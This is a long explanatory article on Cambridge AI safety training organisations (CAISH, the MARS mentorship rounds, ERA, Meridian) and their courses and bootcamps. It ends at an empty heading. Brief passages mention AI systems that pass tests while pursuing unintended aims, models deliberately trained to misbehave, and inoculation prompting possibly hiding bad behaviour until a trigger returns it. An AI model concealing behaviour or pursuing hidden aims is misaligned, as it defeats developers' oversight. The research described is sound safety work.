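# AI safety training for students in Cambridge: the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, the MARS mentorship programme and the ERA fellowship

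## The Cambridge organisations and how they are related

Two small organisations in Cambridge, England, train students and early-career researchers to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs reading groups, workshops and a part-time research programme called MARS, in which participants do a project under an experienced researcher. ERA runs a paid, full-time research fellowship. A third organisation, Meridian, provides an office for people working on these risks, employs CAISH's staff and hosts ERA. All three are close to the University of Cambridge, but none is part of it. Names and sponsors have changed several times since 2021, so older documents can seem to describe more organisations than have existed.

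### The basic terms

AI safety is technical and political work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub emphasises the worst outcomes, and its home page defines the field as the effort to prevent "catastrophic failures" as AI grows more capable and complex.

Alignment belongs to the technical side. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that does well on every test while pursuing something slightly different from what they wanted. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Other researchers assume this may fail and look for ways to monitor and restrain a system with the wrong aims.

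AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. ERA has a separate track, technical AI governance, for governance questions that are engineering questions. A fellow on that track might study how a regulator could spot a system that crosses a danger threshold, or how computer hardware could let an inspector check compliance without exposing private data.

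An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre inside the University, studies risks from AI as well as biological and environmental risks.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good, and then do it. Many came to see existential risks as among the most important problems because so many future lives depend on avoiding them. This led a local EA group to teach AI safety in Cambridge.

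Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows. In a July 2025 job advert, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub described the task as moving people from "interested in AI safety" to "working on AI safety problems".

### Why field-builders start with students

The case for field-building starts from a shortage of researchers. In *Mission*, a short statement on its website, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) calls a powerful and misaligned AI possibly the greatest threat humanity has ever faced, and says that "paradoxically few people" work seriously on the problem. The organisers give no figure. If they are right, an extra researcher adds more here than in a crowded field, and someone who brings in several researchers adds more still. In a recruitment post signed "Harrison", CAISH's co-director in early 2025 argued that a field-builder often shapes the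 direction of AI safety more than an individual researcher does, for instance by choosing which researchers to put forward as mentors. The post was advertising a field-building job, so Harrison had a reason to emphasise the role's influence.

Students are the obvious people to approach because they are still choosing a career. They can try AI safety for a summer and then drop it, whereas someone ten years into another profession has a salary and a reputation to give up. In *Announcing ERA*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ERA's founder, Nandini Shiralkar (writing as nandini, 2022), reported that more than 60% of that year's fellows were undergraduates. Cambridge also has researchers for the students to learn from. Erlebach (2023), then CAISH's only full-time organiser, pointed out that the city has a high concentration of people working on AI safety, particularly in the laboratory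 of the machine learning researcher David Krueger.

Mentors are also scarce. A beginner can learn the literature from a reading list, but judging which question deserves three months of work is much harder, and most people need help from someone who has already done research in the field. The field is young, so few people have that experience, and those who do have other work. The evidence of a shortage in Cambridge is indirect. A commenter on Shiralkar's announcement said the 2022 fellowship received 650 applications for 24 places. Demand for supervised research exceeded supply, though money and accommodation may have limited the places as much as the number of mentors did.

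The Cambridge programmes look for mentors well beyond Cambridge. ERA also employs research managers, who keep projects on course without setting their scientific direction, so mentors can spend their limited time on the science.

Newcomers need supervision before they can supervise anyone else, so in its first years a training programme uses up supervision, which the field is short of. The programme is worthwhile only if enough participants stay in the field who would not have entered it anyway. Researchers call the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme its counterfactual effect. This effect is much harder to check than the rest of the case for a programme.

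### From student projects to paid organisations

In 2021 EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran an online AI safety seminar for beginners. That April, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started as a project at the University to raise awareness of existential risks and promote research on them. Its flagship programme was a summer research fellowship, which first ran that year. ERA credits Shiralkar, then an engineering student at Cambridge, with founding the programme.

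EA Cambridge gained a legal company on 30 September 2021, when Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC was incorporated, according to *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* on Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. A community interest company (CIC) is a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose, and the law ties its assets to that purpose. This one has no share capital, so nobody can buy or sell a stake in it. Eve McCormick was a director from its incorporation until June 2023, according to Companies House's record for Eve Ellen McCormick.

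CAISH followed in September 2022, according to a 2023 notice by Hannah Erlebach, which does not name a founder. For most of CAISH's first year, Erlebach was its only full-time organiser, and it ran reading groups, supervised group projects and two machine learning bootcamps. When she stepped down in summer 2023, she used the notice to invite successors to apply for their own funding through a fellowship for university organisers offered by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. CAISH members worked from a shared space in the city centre that was already called the Meridian Office.

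By late 2022 CERI had come to include quite different activities. Students ran some alone, such as an introductory course on existential risks, and ran others, including the fellowship, with full-time organisers. On 13 December 2022 Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would leave CERI. A new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would run it from 2023, and CERI would go back to being a University student group with local events.

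Shiralkar said CERI changed its name to ERA because people kept having to explain whether they meant CERI, CHERI, SERI, BERI or LERI. When one reader objected that dropping "Cambridge" gave up prestige, she replied that the new name left room to run a similar programme elsewhere, and that the 2023 edition would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship. ERA narrowed its research to AI in 2024, and after that it mostly stopped spelling out the acronym.

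CAISH moved under Meridian more gradually, with no single date for the change. According to Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, the effective altruism company moved its registered office from Anglesey to Sidney Street, in the centre of Cambridge, in March 2023. On 8 May 2024 it changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC. By February 2025 it legally employed CAISH's staff, as Harrison told applicants, and the Meridian team handled CAISH's operations. In its advert that July, CAISH described itself as "housed under Meridian Cambridge". Within two years CAISH had gone from one organiser on a personal grant to roughly a department of a company set up by a different student movement.

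### Who employs whom

Meridian is the only one of the three with a clear legal identity. CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic*, a commercial digest of company filings, lists six directors and about ten employees, though its figures are rounded. The ten presumably include CAISH's staff, whom the company employs. Three of the directors (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Richard Moulange and Glen Webster) joined in May 2026. Meridian also runs its own programme of residencies, which last three to twelve months and include workspace and research management, according to Meridian Cambridge's recruitment notice *Visiting Researcher*.

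CAISH is smaller. In early 2025 it had two full-time staff and wanted a third, according to *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, its application form for the post. That summer it sought a programme manager to help run both MARS and a visiting researchers programme, apparently the one that Meridian advertises under its own name. In practice CAISH and Meridian are hardly separate, and CAISH is best understood as the part of Meridian that deals with AI safety students.

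ERA is a separate organisation, and its legal form is harder to establish. It began without a company of its own. In 2023 its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. A fiscal sponsor receives a project's grants, employs its staff and keeps its accounts, while the project's leaders decide what to do. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists these services, with fees that typically start at 14% for new projects. In a testimonial for Rethink Priorities, Shiralkar wrote that the arrangement had spared her team "operational hassles" and let them run 34 events for the fellows.

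It is unclear whether the sponsorship continues. ERA's 2025 job advert, *Programme Manager / Director*, still used the phrase "nonprofit project". ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy*, where a registered company or charity would normally identify itself, contains no registered name or number.

ERA is the largest of the three by headcount. In late 2024 it listed nine people, five of them research managers. By 2026 it listed 27, made up of sixteen research managers and a programmes team of eleven that included Shiralkar as founder, Jonathan Dannevig as programme director and Marcus Norton as director of operations. As it grew, ERA went from one annual fellowship in 2025 to five or more programmes a year. The 27 are probably not all full-time employees, since several of the research managers have posts elsewhere, including at the RAND Corporation and the risk-research group SaferAI.

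ERA and Meridian seem to have people in common as well as an office. In June 2023 Robert Alexander Harling became a director of what is now Meridian Impact CIC, and a Robert Harling was ERA's associate director in late 2024. Richard Moulange, who joined Meridian's board in 2026, has the same name as a former ERA research manager. The register does not show whether these are the same people, but they probably are. If so, the two organisations are legally separate, but a small group of people moves quite freely between them.

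The University employs none of these teams, whereas the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is in effect a University department. CAISH has a page on the Students' Union website, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Contact Us*, where it could be mistaken for an ordinary student society, although paid staff run it. ERA has advertised its fellowship as taking place "at the University of Cambridge", and claimed "strong ties" to the University in a 2025 hiring document. Those ties are with individual academics and departments, and ERA is not a University body.

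| Body | Began | Legal form | Leaders and staff | University link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge | By 2021 | Local group; its 2021 company is now Meridian Impact CIC | Eve McCormick, company director 2021–23 | Recruits students |
| CERI | April 2021 | Student group since the split of December 2022 | Students | Student group |
| ERA | 2021 as CERI's fellowship; own name since December 2022 | "Nonprofit project"; Rethink Priorities its sponsor in 2023 | Nandini Shiralkar, founder; 27 people listed in 2026 | Outside the University |
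| CAISH | September 2022 | Part of Meridian, its staff's employer | Hannah Erlebach to 2023; Harrison co-director in early 2025, with two full-time staff | Outside the University; listed by the Students' Union |
| Meridian | Company 2021; present name May 2024 | Community interest company | Six directors, about ten employees in 2026 | Outside the University |

Some names in older documents have since changed. The CERI Fellowship of 2021 and 2022, the ERA Cambridge Fellowship of 2023 and today's ERA:AI Fellowship are the same programme. Open Philanthropy treats them as one in its grant records, and ERA gives 2021 as its founding year. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC and Meridian Impact CIC are the same company, with one registration number. However, EA Cambridge did not become Meridian. Meridian Cambridge's events calendar for autumn 2025 still lists it as a separate organiser, with a weekly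 co-working session in Meridian's rooms.

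## Reading groups, workshops and bootcamps for beginners

In early 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) described its courses on its home page as a pipeline into its research. Beginners read, discuss or program for a few weeks and can then apply for MARS, the part-time programme with outside mentors. EA Cambridge ran the first of these courses before CAISH existed. CAISH has since tried weekly reading groups, residential programming camps and a workshop series with a selection stage partway through.

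### The online seminar of 2021

Cambridge had discussion groups on AI safety well before it had a course. talks.cam, the University's public listing of talks, has 38 meetings between October 2017 and January 2020 on how to make AI systems act on human values, most of them on Wednesdays in an Engineering Department seminar room. By late 2020 the only regular activity left was a reading group whose members chose a paper or blog post to discuss. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, and the experienced members kept explaining the same ideas.

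In November 2020 Richard Ngo, a Cambridge PhD student who had spoken in the earlier series, offered to write a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge tested it from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, led the other. The ten joined partly to learn how to lead such cohorts themselves.

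Applications for a public round opened in late May. The organisers expected about 50 and received about 260 (their own totals differ by ten), perhaps because much of the world was under lockdown. They accepted 168 people, as many as their 28 discussion leaders could take. Five of the leaders took two cohorts, so there were 33 cohorts of about five people each. Most participants lived outside the UK.

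The course began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for people new to machine learning, the methods used to train modern AI systems. Each week for seven weeks, cohorts did about two hours of reading and then met on Zoom for an hour and a half. Participants reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week. Afterwards they could spend roughly ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

The organisers wanted the members of each cohort to have similar backgrounds. They ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career stage, then split the ranking into groups of fifteen participants and added three facilitators of similar rank to each. A scheduling program then looked for three weekly slots per group, each suiting five participants and a facilitator.

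The "AGI" in the seminar's title stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In that autumn's revised curriculum, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, the first week has four core readings that take 80 minutes in total. In one of them, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods with more computing power behind them have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Another summarises a forecast that developers would probably be able to train networks as large as a human brain within four decades. The second week covers how an AGI might come to have goals its developers did not intend.

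Later weeks cover proposed remedies. Developers can train a system on human behaviour and judgements, for example, but people cannot reliably judge work that is too complicated for them. Some researchers therefore propose breaking such work into pieces small enough for a person to check. The last week of reading covers governance. In summer 2021, cohorts interested mainly in governance followed a separate short curriculum instead of the final three weeks.

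About half the participants (83) filled in the organisers' survey at the end. On average, they gave their facilitators 8.4 out of 10, the discussions 7.8 and the written exercises 5.7. They put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, and recalled it as 57.5% before the course. The organisers asked both questions at the end because applicants have a reason to sound keen on an application form. But people who have just enjoyed a course may wrongly remember being less committed beforehand. Those who did not answer probably liked the course less. On these figures, the average respondent was already more likely than not to enter the field before the course.

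The survey also asked whether the course had changed how worried people were about AI. Of those who answered, 42% were more worried, 49% were as worried as before and 5% were less worried. The readings mainly presented the case for concern, and the organisers wondered in their review whether they needed a separate programme that weighed the arguments on both sides.

The organisers published a long list of mistakes. They thought they had probably rejected good candidates for being terse, because the application form had open-ended questions that some people answered at length and others in a sentence. The scheduling tool showed people in India one hour of the day instead of 24. Participants got full details of the final project only around week six, and a talk on how research leads to practical change came when the projects were nearly over. Some cohorts lost almost all their participants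 while others thrived. Most participants did not do the exercises because facilitators did not ask about them. Much of this happened because one person had organised most of the course without a proper team.

Experienced teachers were scarce as well. Facilitators received an hour of training, and the fifteen who answered a survey had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the course started, so some were leading discussions of papers they had only just read. Participants still rated them highly, which suggests that a well-prepared peer may teach a first course nearly as well as a researcher.

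Some researchers opposed the course because they had learned by working through the original papers and blog posts and thought that anyone serious could do the same. A more troubling objection was that a course about AGI would draw people into building it before anyone knew how to make it safe. One of the founders later answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AGI a public topic anyway. The founder conceded that these answers had not satisfied everyone, and the point about ChatGPT does not justify a decision made in 2021.

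EA Cambridge planned a third round for January to March 2022, with separate technical and governance tracks and an £800 stipend for facilitators who wanted it. The course, by then called AI Safety Fundamentals, later moved to a new organisation, BlueDot Impact. It had by that point grown far beyond its original purpose of preparing people for a Cambridge reading group.

### CAISH's reading groups

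CAISH based its reading groups on the same curriculum in its first year, according to Erlebach, who does not say how large the groups were. By then the curriculum was a standard resource for student groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) pointed university organisers to a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour weekly session, which suits groups whose members tend not to read in advance.

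The introductory course also became a way into CAISH's membership. CAISH's *Membership Application* requires a good knowledge of AI safety, for example from having completed the "Intro fellowship". Members meet regularly to discuss papers with invited researchers, who have included David Krueger from the University and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. Members also get priority for office desks and places on CAISH's programmes, and an early invitation to a weekend workshop in winter. The old reading group had mixed beginners with experts and lost the beginners. CAISH separated them by making the course the normal preparation for the paper discussions.

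CAISH ran the AI Safety Policy Fellowship, a reading group for students interested in politics and law. It ran for six weeks from 5 February in Lent term, almost certainly in 2024, because the dates and weekdays match that year. Cohorts of five to eight met weekly in the Meridian office. Before the term, CAISH advertised for facilitators who knew the material well enough to answer questions. Only the facilitators were paid, for two hours a week, and CAISH provided dinner.

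The syllabus covered AI-induced explosive growth, the idea that economic growth could accelerate enormously once AI does much of the work. It also covered compute governance, which means regulating AI through the specialised chips that developers need. Unlike software, these chips are physical goods that a government can count and restrict. Earlier participants had been undergraduates and graduate students from law, economics and master's courses in AI ethics or technology policy, with a few from technical subjects. CAISH's advert listed no entry requirement for participants.

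### Two machine-learning camps in 2023

Ngo did not design the reading curriculum to teach programming or machine learning, as the introduction to a later version makes clear. A mathematics student could finish it with a good idea of what alignment researchers worry about but be unable to run an experiment. CAISH filled that gap with two camps in 2023.

Both used material from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, had created it for people interested in alignment. The first run, in January 2022, had 28 participants. After a second run that August, Redwood had no plans for another, but it let people request the curriculum.

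Barnard, Hardie and colleagues organised the first Cambridge camp jointly with CAISH. It ran from 2 to 10 January 2023 and covered the first two weeks of MLAB. They wanted people with strong quantitative skills and little or no experience of machine learning who intended to do safety research that needed it. Programming experience was preferable but not essential, though the organisers warned in *Apply for the ML upskilling winter camp in Cambridge, UK* that weaker programmers would have to study Python on their own beforehand. Participants stayed at Emmanuel College and worked through the material largely by themselves, while mentors paid £200 a day answered questions. Up to 20 people could attend in person. The bar for joining online was higher because the organisers expected online participants to make much less progress.

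The second camp, CaMLAB, ran from 26 March to 8 April 2023. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub planned for 20 to 25 participants and provided free teaching and accommodation. Applicants had to be confident programmers and comfortable with first-year university mathematics, especially linear algebra, and had to complete 12 to 24 hours of preparatory work if accepted. The January organisers had asked that applicants intend to work on AI safety, but CaMLAB was also open to people who were interested without being committed, and to people in AI governance who wanted to understand the technology better.

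Participants programmed in pairs on weekdays, changing partners daily at the January camp. Teaching assistants gave a short lecture each morning. The planned timetable was as follows.

| Day | Task | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple raytracer | Drawing a scene by calculating where rays of light land, as practice with PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning |
| 2 | Convolutions | The operation by which many image-recognition networks detect local patterns |
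| 3 | ResNet | Building a well-known image-recognition network |
| 4 | Backpropagation framework | Writing the code that works out how to correct a network's errors |
| 5 | Model training | Choosing the settings that control how a network learns |
| 8 | GPT | Building a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT |
| 9–10 | Mechanistic interpretability | Working out from a network's internal numbers what it is computing |
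| 11–12 | Reinforcement learning | Training a system by rewarding what it does |

The exercise for day 4 shows what "building your own" means. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them to reduce the network's errors. Backpropagation works out which way to change each one. PyTorch does this automatically, so most programmers never see it happen. The principle can be shown with one input, *x* = 3, and two adjustable numbers, a weight *w* = 2 and a constant *b* = 1.

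1. The program calculates the network's prediction, *p* = *wx* + *b* = 7. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (7 − 5)² = 4. The program keeps a record of each operation and of the numbers that went into it.
2. It then works backwards from the error. The rate at which (*p* − 5)² changes as *p* changes is 2(*p* − 5), which is 4 here. A tiny increase in the prediction would therefore raise the error four times as much.
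3. The prediction in turn depends on *w* and *b*. When *w* rises, *p* rises three times as fast, because *x* is 3. When *b* rises, *p* rises by the same amount. By the chain rule of calculus the program multiplies the rates along each path: 4 × 3 = 12 for *w* and 4 × 1 = 4 for *b*. These results are the gradients.
4. The program moves each number a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, *w* becomes 1.88 and *b* becomes 0.96. The new prediction is 6.6 and the error has fallen from 4 to 2.56.

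Training repeats these steps many times over many examples. A full framework needs a backward rule for every operation, and when a number affects the error by more than one path, the framework must add up the gradients from all the paths. A beginner who forgets to add them gets a network that trains badly without producing an error message, and it is useful to have seen this happen once.

Future safety researchers need this because the central worry in alignment is what training produces. Gradients determine every change that training makes to a network, and researchers also use them to find which internal parts contributed to a particular answer. The same reasoning explains day 8, since someone who has built a GPT knows where information is stored and how it moves between layers, which the next two days of interpretability work require. *Building a transformer from scratch*, a report by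 a participant in a challenge to do so, says that experienced people in the field commonly advise beginners to check whether they can build a transformer, the type of network inside GPT, from nothing.

Some people who took MLAB were surprised by how little alignment it contained. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* explains that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so students might as well learn the systems first. This is a good argument for the curriculum, but if the skills are the same, the camp also prepares people to make AI more powerful, and only the participants' intentions distinguish the two uses. That is some reason for January's stricter condition about motives.

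The January camp had 125 applicants for 20 places, so it accepted about one in six, whereas the 2021 seminar had accepted about two in three. In feedback published by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), 94% of January's participants thought the camp a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and 82% found it better than expected. The percentages fit a group of 17 respondents, so 94% probably means 16 people. The feedback is good evidence that they enjoyed the camp, though they had won competitive places with free lodging in a Cambridge college, and CAISH quoted them in an advert for the next camp. Teams that included participants and teaching assistants also took first and second place that month in an interpretability contest run by Apart Research, another AI safety organisation, which is a less subjective sign that some of them could use what they had learned.

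ARENA, a later and separate bootcamp that drew partly on MLAB, planned at least 240 hours of study for its second edition, including eight days on transformers and interpretability. CaMLAB's ten working days, at eight hours each, come to about a third of that.

### The 2025 Fast-Track

In Lent term 2025 CAISH ran the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, a six-week introductory course held entirely in person in Cambridge, with a technical track and a governance and policy track. It took 3 to 5 hours a week, including reading, assignments and social events, or 18 to 30 hours in total. That is slightly less than participants in the 2021 seminar had spent on the reading and discussions.

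Everyone took the same first stage, which consisted of one to three workshops on the basic ideas of AI safety and the reasons for working on it. CAISH called this stage "Context Loading", after the information a language model takes in before it answers. The second stage, "Inference Time", was named after the point when a trained model is put to use. It offered workshops and lectures by academics and professionals, ranging from Python programming sessions to policy discussions. Participants chose among these and had to attend at least four to complete the programme.

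To continue to the second stage, participants had to attend the introductory workshops and complete their assignments to a satisfactory standard, and CAISH warned that some would not get through. This looks like a response to the problems of 2021, when the organisers had to guess from a form who would do the work, and some cohorts then dwindled. A completed assignment is better evidence of commitment than an application, and it gives people who wrote terse applications a second chance. The requirement also meant that participants could no longer neglect the exercises and still continue. It disadvantages people who are interested but busy, and CAISH did not state how many places the second stage had or how strictly it would mark.

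The first stage was easier to get into. Undergraduates, graduate students, academics and working professionals who lived in or near Cambridge or London could all apply, and CAISH might pay the fares of Londoners who could not otherwise come. Applicants did not need a background in AI, though having one helped technical applicants. On the application form, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety Fast Track* (2025), candidates uploaded a CV and chose a track. CAISH asked them to write their own answers, saying that it could usually tell when a language model had written them and that the result was often worse.

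The Fast-Track covered a very wide range of subjects for a course of four workshops. CAISH's listed questions included when AI might surpass people in all relevant fields, whether sanctions on the chip industry worsen or reduce rivalry between the major powers, and how to reverse-engineer a neural network. Four workshops cannot teach anyone to reverse-engineer a network, a subject to which the two camps had given two whole days in 2023. The course is better understood as a way for people to find out what they might want to study properly.

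The early application deadline was 14 February and the general one was 7 March. Introductory workshops took place in both months, so someone who applied at the later deadline had to fit the introduction, the assignments and four more workshops into the rest of March.

### What CAISH has offered since autumn 2025

In summer 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) sought a programme manager who would also design workshops, lectures and a fellowship for Cambridge students and professionals, both technical and non-technical. More has been published about the following year's events than about its courses. In autumn 2025 Meridian Cambridge listed a weekly CAISH social alongside research talks and a course on language models in the University's Engineering Department. At least one of the socials included a lecture. At Meridian's *CAISH x Cam Biosecurity Hub*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for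 Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, spoke about how AI might help people make biological weapons, followed by food and questions.

CAISH also planned *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* for students who were no longer beginners. The scheme would pay technically skilled Cambridge students to work eight hours a week for one term with AI safety professionals in the city, apparently from October 2025. There would be fewer than ten posts, and the ideal candidate had completed ARENA or something equivalent, so a student who had done only the Fast-Track would have struggled to qualify. CAISH was still gauging demand when it described the scheme, so the scheme may have changed or never started.

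By spring 2026 CAISH was hosting Meridian's speaker series, *How do we solve alignment?*. At one session an ERA fellow, Henry Colbert, presented his work on inoculation prompting. Researchers sometimes find that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave generally. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent. Colbert planned to discuss whether the method merely hides the behaviour until some trigger brings it back. Attendees needed the organisers' approval and were encouraged to read his post beforehand. A newcomer would have got little from the session without taking a course first.

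It is unclear whether the Fast-Track ran again in 2025–26. In August 2026 the Students' Union website still listed a six-week Fast-Track among the main activities of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), but gave no dates. CAISH does not seem to have announced a beginners' course for 2026–27 yet, though the academic year has only just begun and its 2025 course did not start until February.

### How students hear of the courses, and how many stay

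In 2021 the organisers recruited through mailing lists for people interested in AI safety and the channels of effective altruism groups. Most of the people they reached therefore already knew of the subject, which fits the high career interest participants recalled having before the course. CAISH also advertised its camps and facilitator roles on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has since looked for students through more ordinary channels. The sign-up form for its start-of-term social, *CAISH Start-of-Term Social RSVP*, invites people who are new to AI safety to come and learn about the term's courses. Newcomers are also welcome at its *Weekly Social*. University departments help with publicity, including outside Cambridge. In April 2026, CAISH advertised MARS through Oxford's Mathematical Institute.

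Well-known speakers draw the largest crowds. Seventy-six people attended CAISH's *Matt Clifford on AI and Power*, a talk at Jesus College by an investor who had represented the prime minister in preparing Britain's AI Safety Summit. Thirteen attended Colbert's session on inoculation prompting. Meridian listed five people as registered at one point before a later talk in the same series, on the danger that AI will concentrate power in very few hands. The events had different purposes, and a discussion of unfinished research works better with 13 people than with 76. But most people who come to hear a famous speaker clearly do not go on to a weekly technical seminar.

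Attendance at the courses is harder to establish. In the 2021 seminar, about 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. One of its founders later put the average completion rate at about 75% for BlueDot Impact's courses and about 20% for many large open online courses. Small groups with a fixed weekly meeting probably explain much of the difference, because the others notice when someone stops coming to a group of five. Participants in the residential camps had even more reason to stay, because they had travelled to Cambridge and were living together for a week or two. CAISH has given no comparable figures for the reading groups or the Fast-Track, and for the Fast-Track it would be hard to separate the people who gave up from those removed by the filter.

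## MARS, a part-time research programme with outside mentors

MARS is open to people who have not taken any of CAISH's courses. Participants work in teams of two to four, and each team has one project and its own mentor. A team spends a week together in person and then works part-time from home for two or three months, without pay. CAISH has started five rounds, the first before June 2024.

### How a round runs

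Mentors propose the projects, and CAISH reviews their proposals as they come in. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* required moderate to advanced experience in AI safety research or policy, a well-defined project that would fit into three months, and a commitment to weekly meetings. For the second round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0* described the ideal project as one on which part-time participants could reach "meaningful milestones" in two to three months.

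When the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) announced the third round, it listed subjects it especially wanted, though mentors could propose others. One was AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are wrong. Another was "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The list also included tests of how well AI systems can do AI research, and chip features that could help enforce rules on AI. CAISH said that a mentor's dedication and clear vision were a key factor in a project's success, but with mentors scarce, it also invited less established researchers to apply if they could show they would lead a project well.

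Mentors in the third round earned $30 an hour. They were expected to spend about ten hours on the project in the first week and meet the team weekly after that. If each meeting took an hour, a mentor would have earned about $600 over the round, so most mentors probably didn't take part for the money.

Applications begin with a general stage. Applicants send a CV, choose technical projects, governance projects or both, and say whether they can attend the week in person. CAISH may then give them a coding test, a written assignment or an interview. Technical applicants need a background in programming or machine learning, and governance applicants need to write and analyse well. For the second round of MARS, CAISH encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every requirement, and said it valued potential and motivation above research experience.

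Those who pass apply to particular mentors. According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, applicants had one week to do this, and it could take up to two hours per mentor. Mentors could then add an interview or test. CAISH planned to finish selection within a month of the 1 October deadline, and the round began on 1 December.

Mentors choose their teams. In the third round, CAISH told them to feel comfortable withdrawing if they found no good collaborators. A strong applicant can therefore miss out on a place because nobody has proposed a suitable project or because a mentor has dropped out. The rule is still sensible, since a mentor who is unhappy with the team will probably give it little time.

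The in-person week includes workshops, talks and project work. CAISH strongly prefers mentors to attend but does not require it. CAISH reported "broadly positive reviews" of the week from mentors and participants, who thought it gave the projects momentum, but published no figures.

After that the teams work remotely. In the second round, participants had to check in once a week with their teammates and once a week with their supervisor, and research managers joined the weekly meetings. CAISH arranged optional co-working sessions for teams in Cambridge, Oxford and London. The round ended in April with a symposium where each team presented its work.

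Applicants for the second and third rounds had to agree to about 8 hours a week, but CAISH elsewhere gave the figure as 8 to 15 hours or more, depending on the project. Someone who signed up for 8 could therefore end up working about twice that. Over ten weeks, 8 to 15 hours a week adds up to 80 to 150 hours per person, not counting the first week. A team of four working 8 hours each puts in 32 hours a week, less than one full-time researcher, and spends some of that time keeping everyone informed.

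### The five rounds

MARS grew out of more informal supervision. According to ERA's *2023 Mentors*, Herbie Bradley, then a second-year PhD student at Cambridge, was supervising several projects through CAISH. CAISH therefore had students who wanted projects, and at least one local researcher willing to guide them, before MARS.

The first round left few records. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from June 2024, thanks MARS for bringing some of its authors together and for paying for computing and in-person "research sprints". So the round already had the main features of the later ones.

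| Round | Dates | In-person week | Deadline and decisions | Projects | What CAISH provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before June 2024 | One or more "sprints" | Unknown | Unknown | Computing and the sprints |
| MARS 2.0 | 13 January to 15 April 2025 | Cambridge, from 13 January | 24 November; 13 December 2024 | Unknown | Lodging, meals, up to £100 for travel |
| MARS 3.0 | 7 July to late September 2025 | Cambridge, 7–13 July | 18 May; 16 June 2025 | Unknown | Lodging, up to $100 for travel within Europe or about $500 for long flights |
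| MARS 4.0 | 1 December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Cambridge | 1 October; 1 November 2025 | Unknown | Lodging, meals, travel support |
| MARS V | July to September or October 2026 | Probably Oxford, 13–19 or 20–26 July | 3 May 2026; decision date unknown | More than 20 | Airfare, visa costs, lodging, meals, at least $2,000 of computing per team |

The information on MARS V's computing budget comes from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an entry on an events website. Technical teams also received subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The entry lists two to four weeks of preparatory work before the in-person week and eight to ten remote weeks after it, so the round could last up to fifteen weeks. CAISH planned a sixth round for December 2026.

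CAISH has not said how many people applied to any round or how many places there were. MARS V had more than 20 projects with teams of two to four, which would mean at least 40 participants, and perhaps more than 80 if most teams were large. Even 40 would be twice the size of the January 2023 programming camp. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats an estimate that part-time remote programmes accept about 20% of applicants. If MARS accepts a similar share, a few hundred people applied to MARS V, but this is only a guess.

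Sources differ on when MARS V ended. CAISH told American students that they would work through September, while the tracker lists the remote phase as running through October. If the ten remote weeks followed the later of the two possible in-person weeks, they would have ended on 4 October, so the difference is probably small.

Two of CAISH's own notices also disagree about where the teams met. In a notice to Oxford's Mathematical Institute on 23 April, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) wrote that the week would take place in Oxford, despite the "Cambridge" in its name. But Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026), which Purdue University in Indiana last updated six days later, puts the week in Cambridge. Oxford is more likely, because whoever wrote that notice expected readers to assume Cambridge and corrected them, whereas "Cambridge"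 is an easy mistake to make after three rounds there. CAISH may have held an in-person week in each city, since the tracker gives two possible sets of dates, but the Oxford notice mentions only one week. Both notices were written before the event, so the plan could have changed again.

### Recruitment beyond Cambridge

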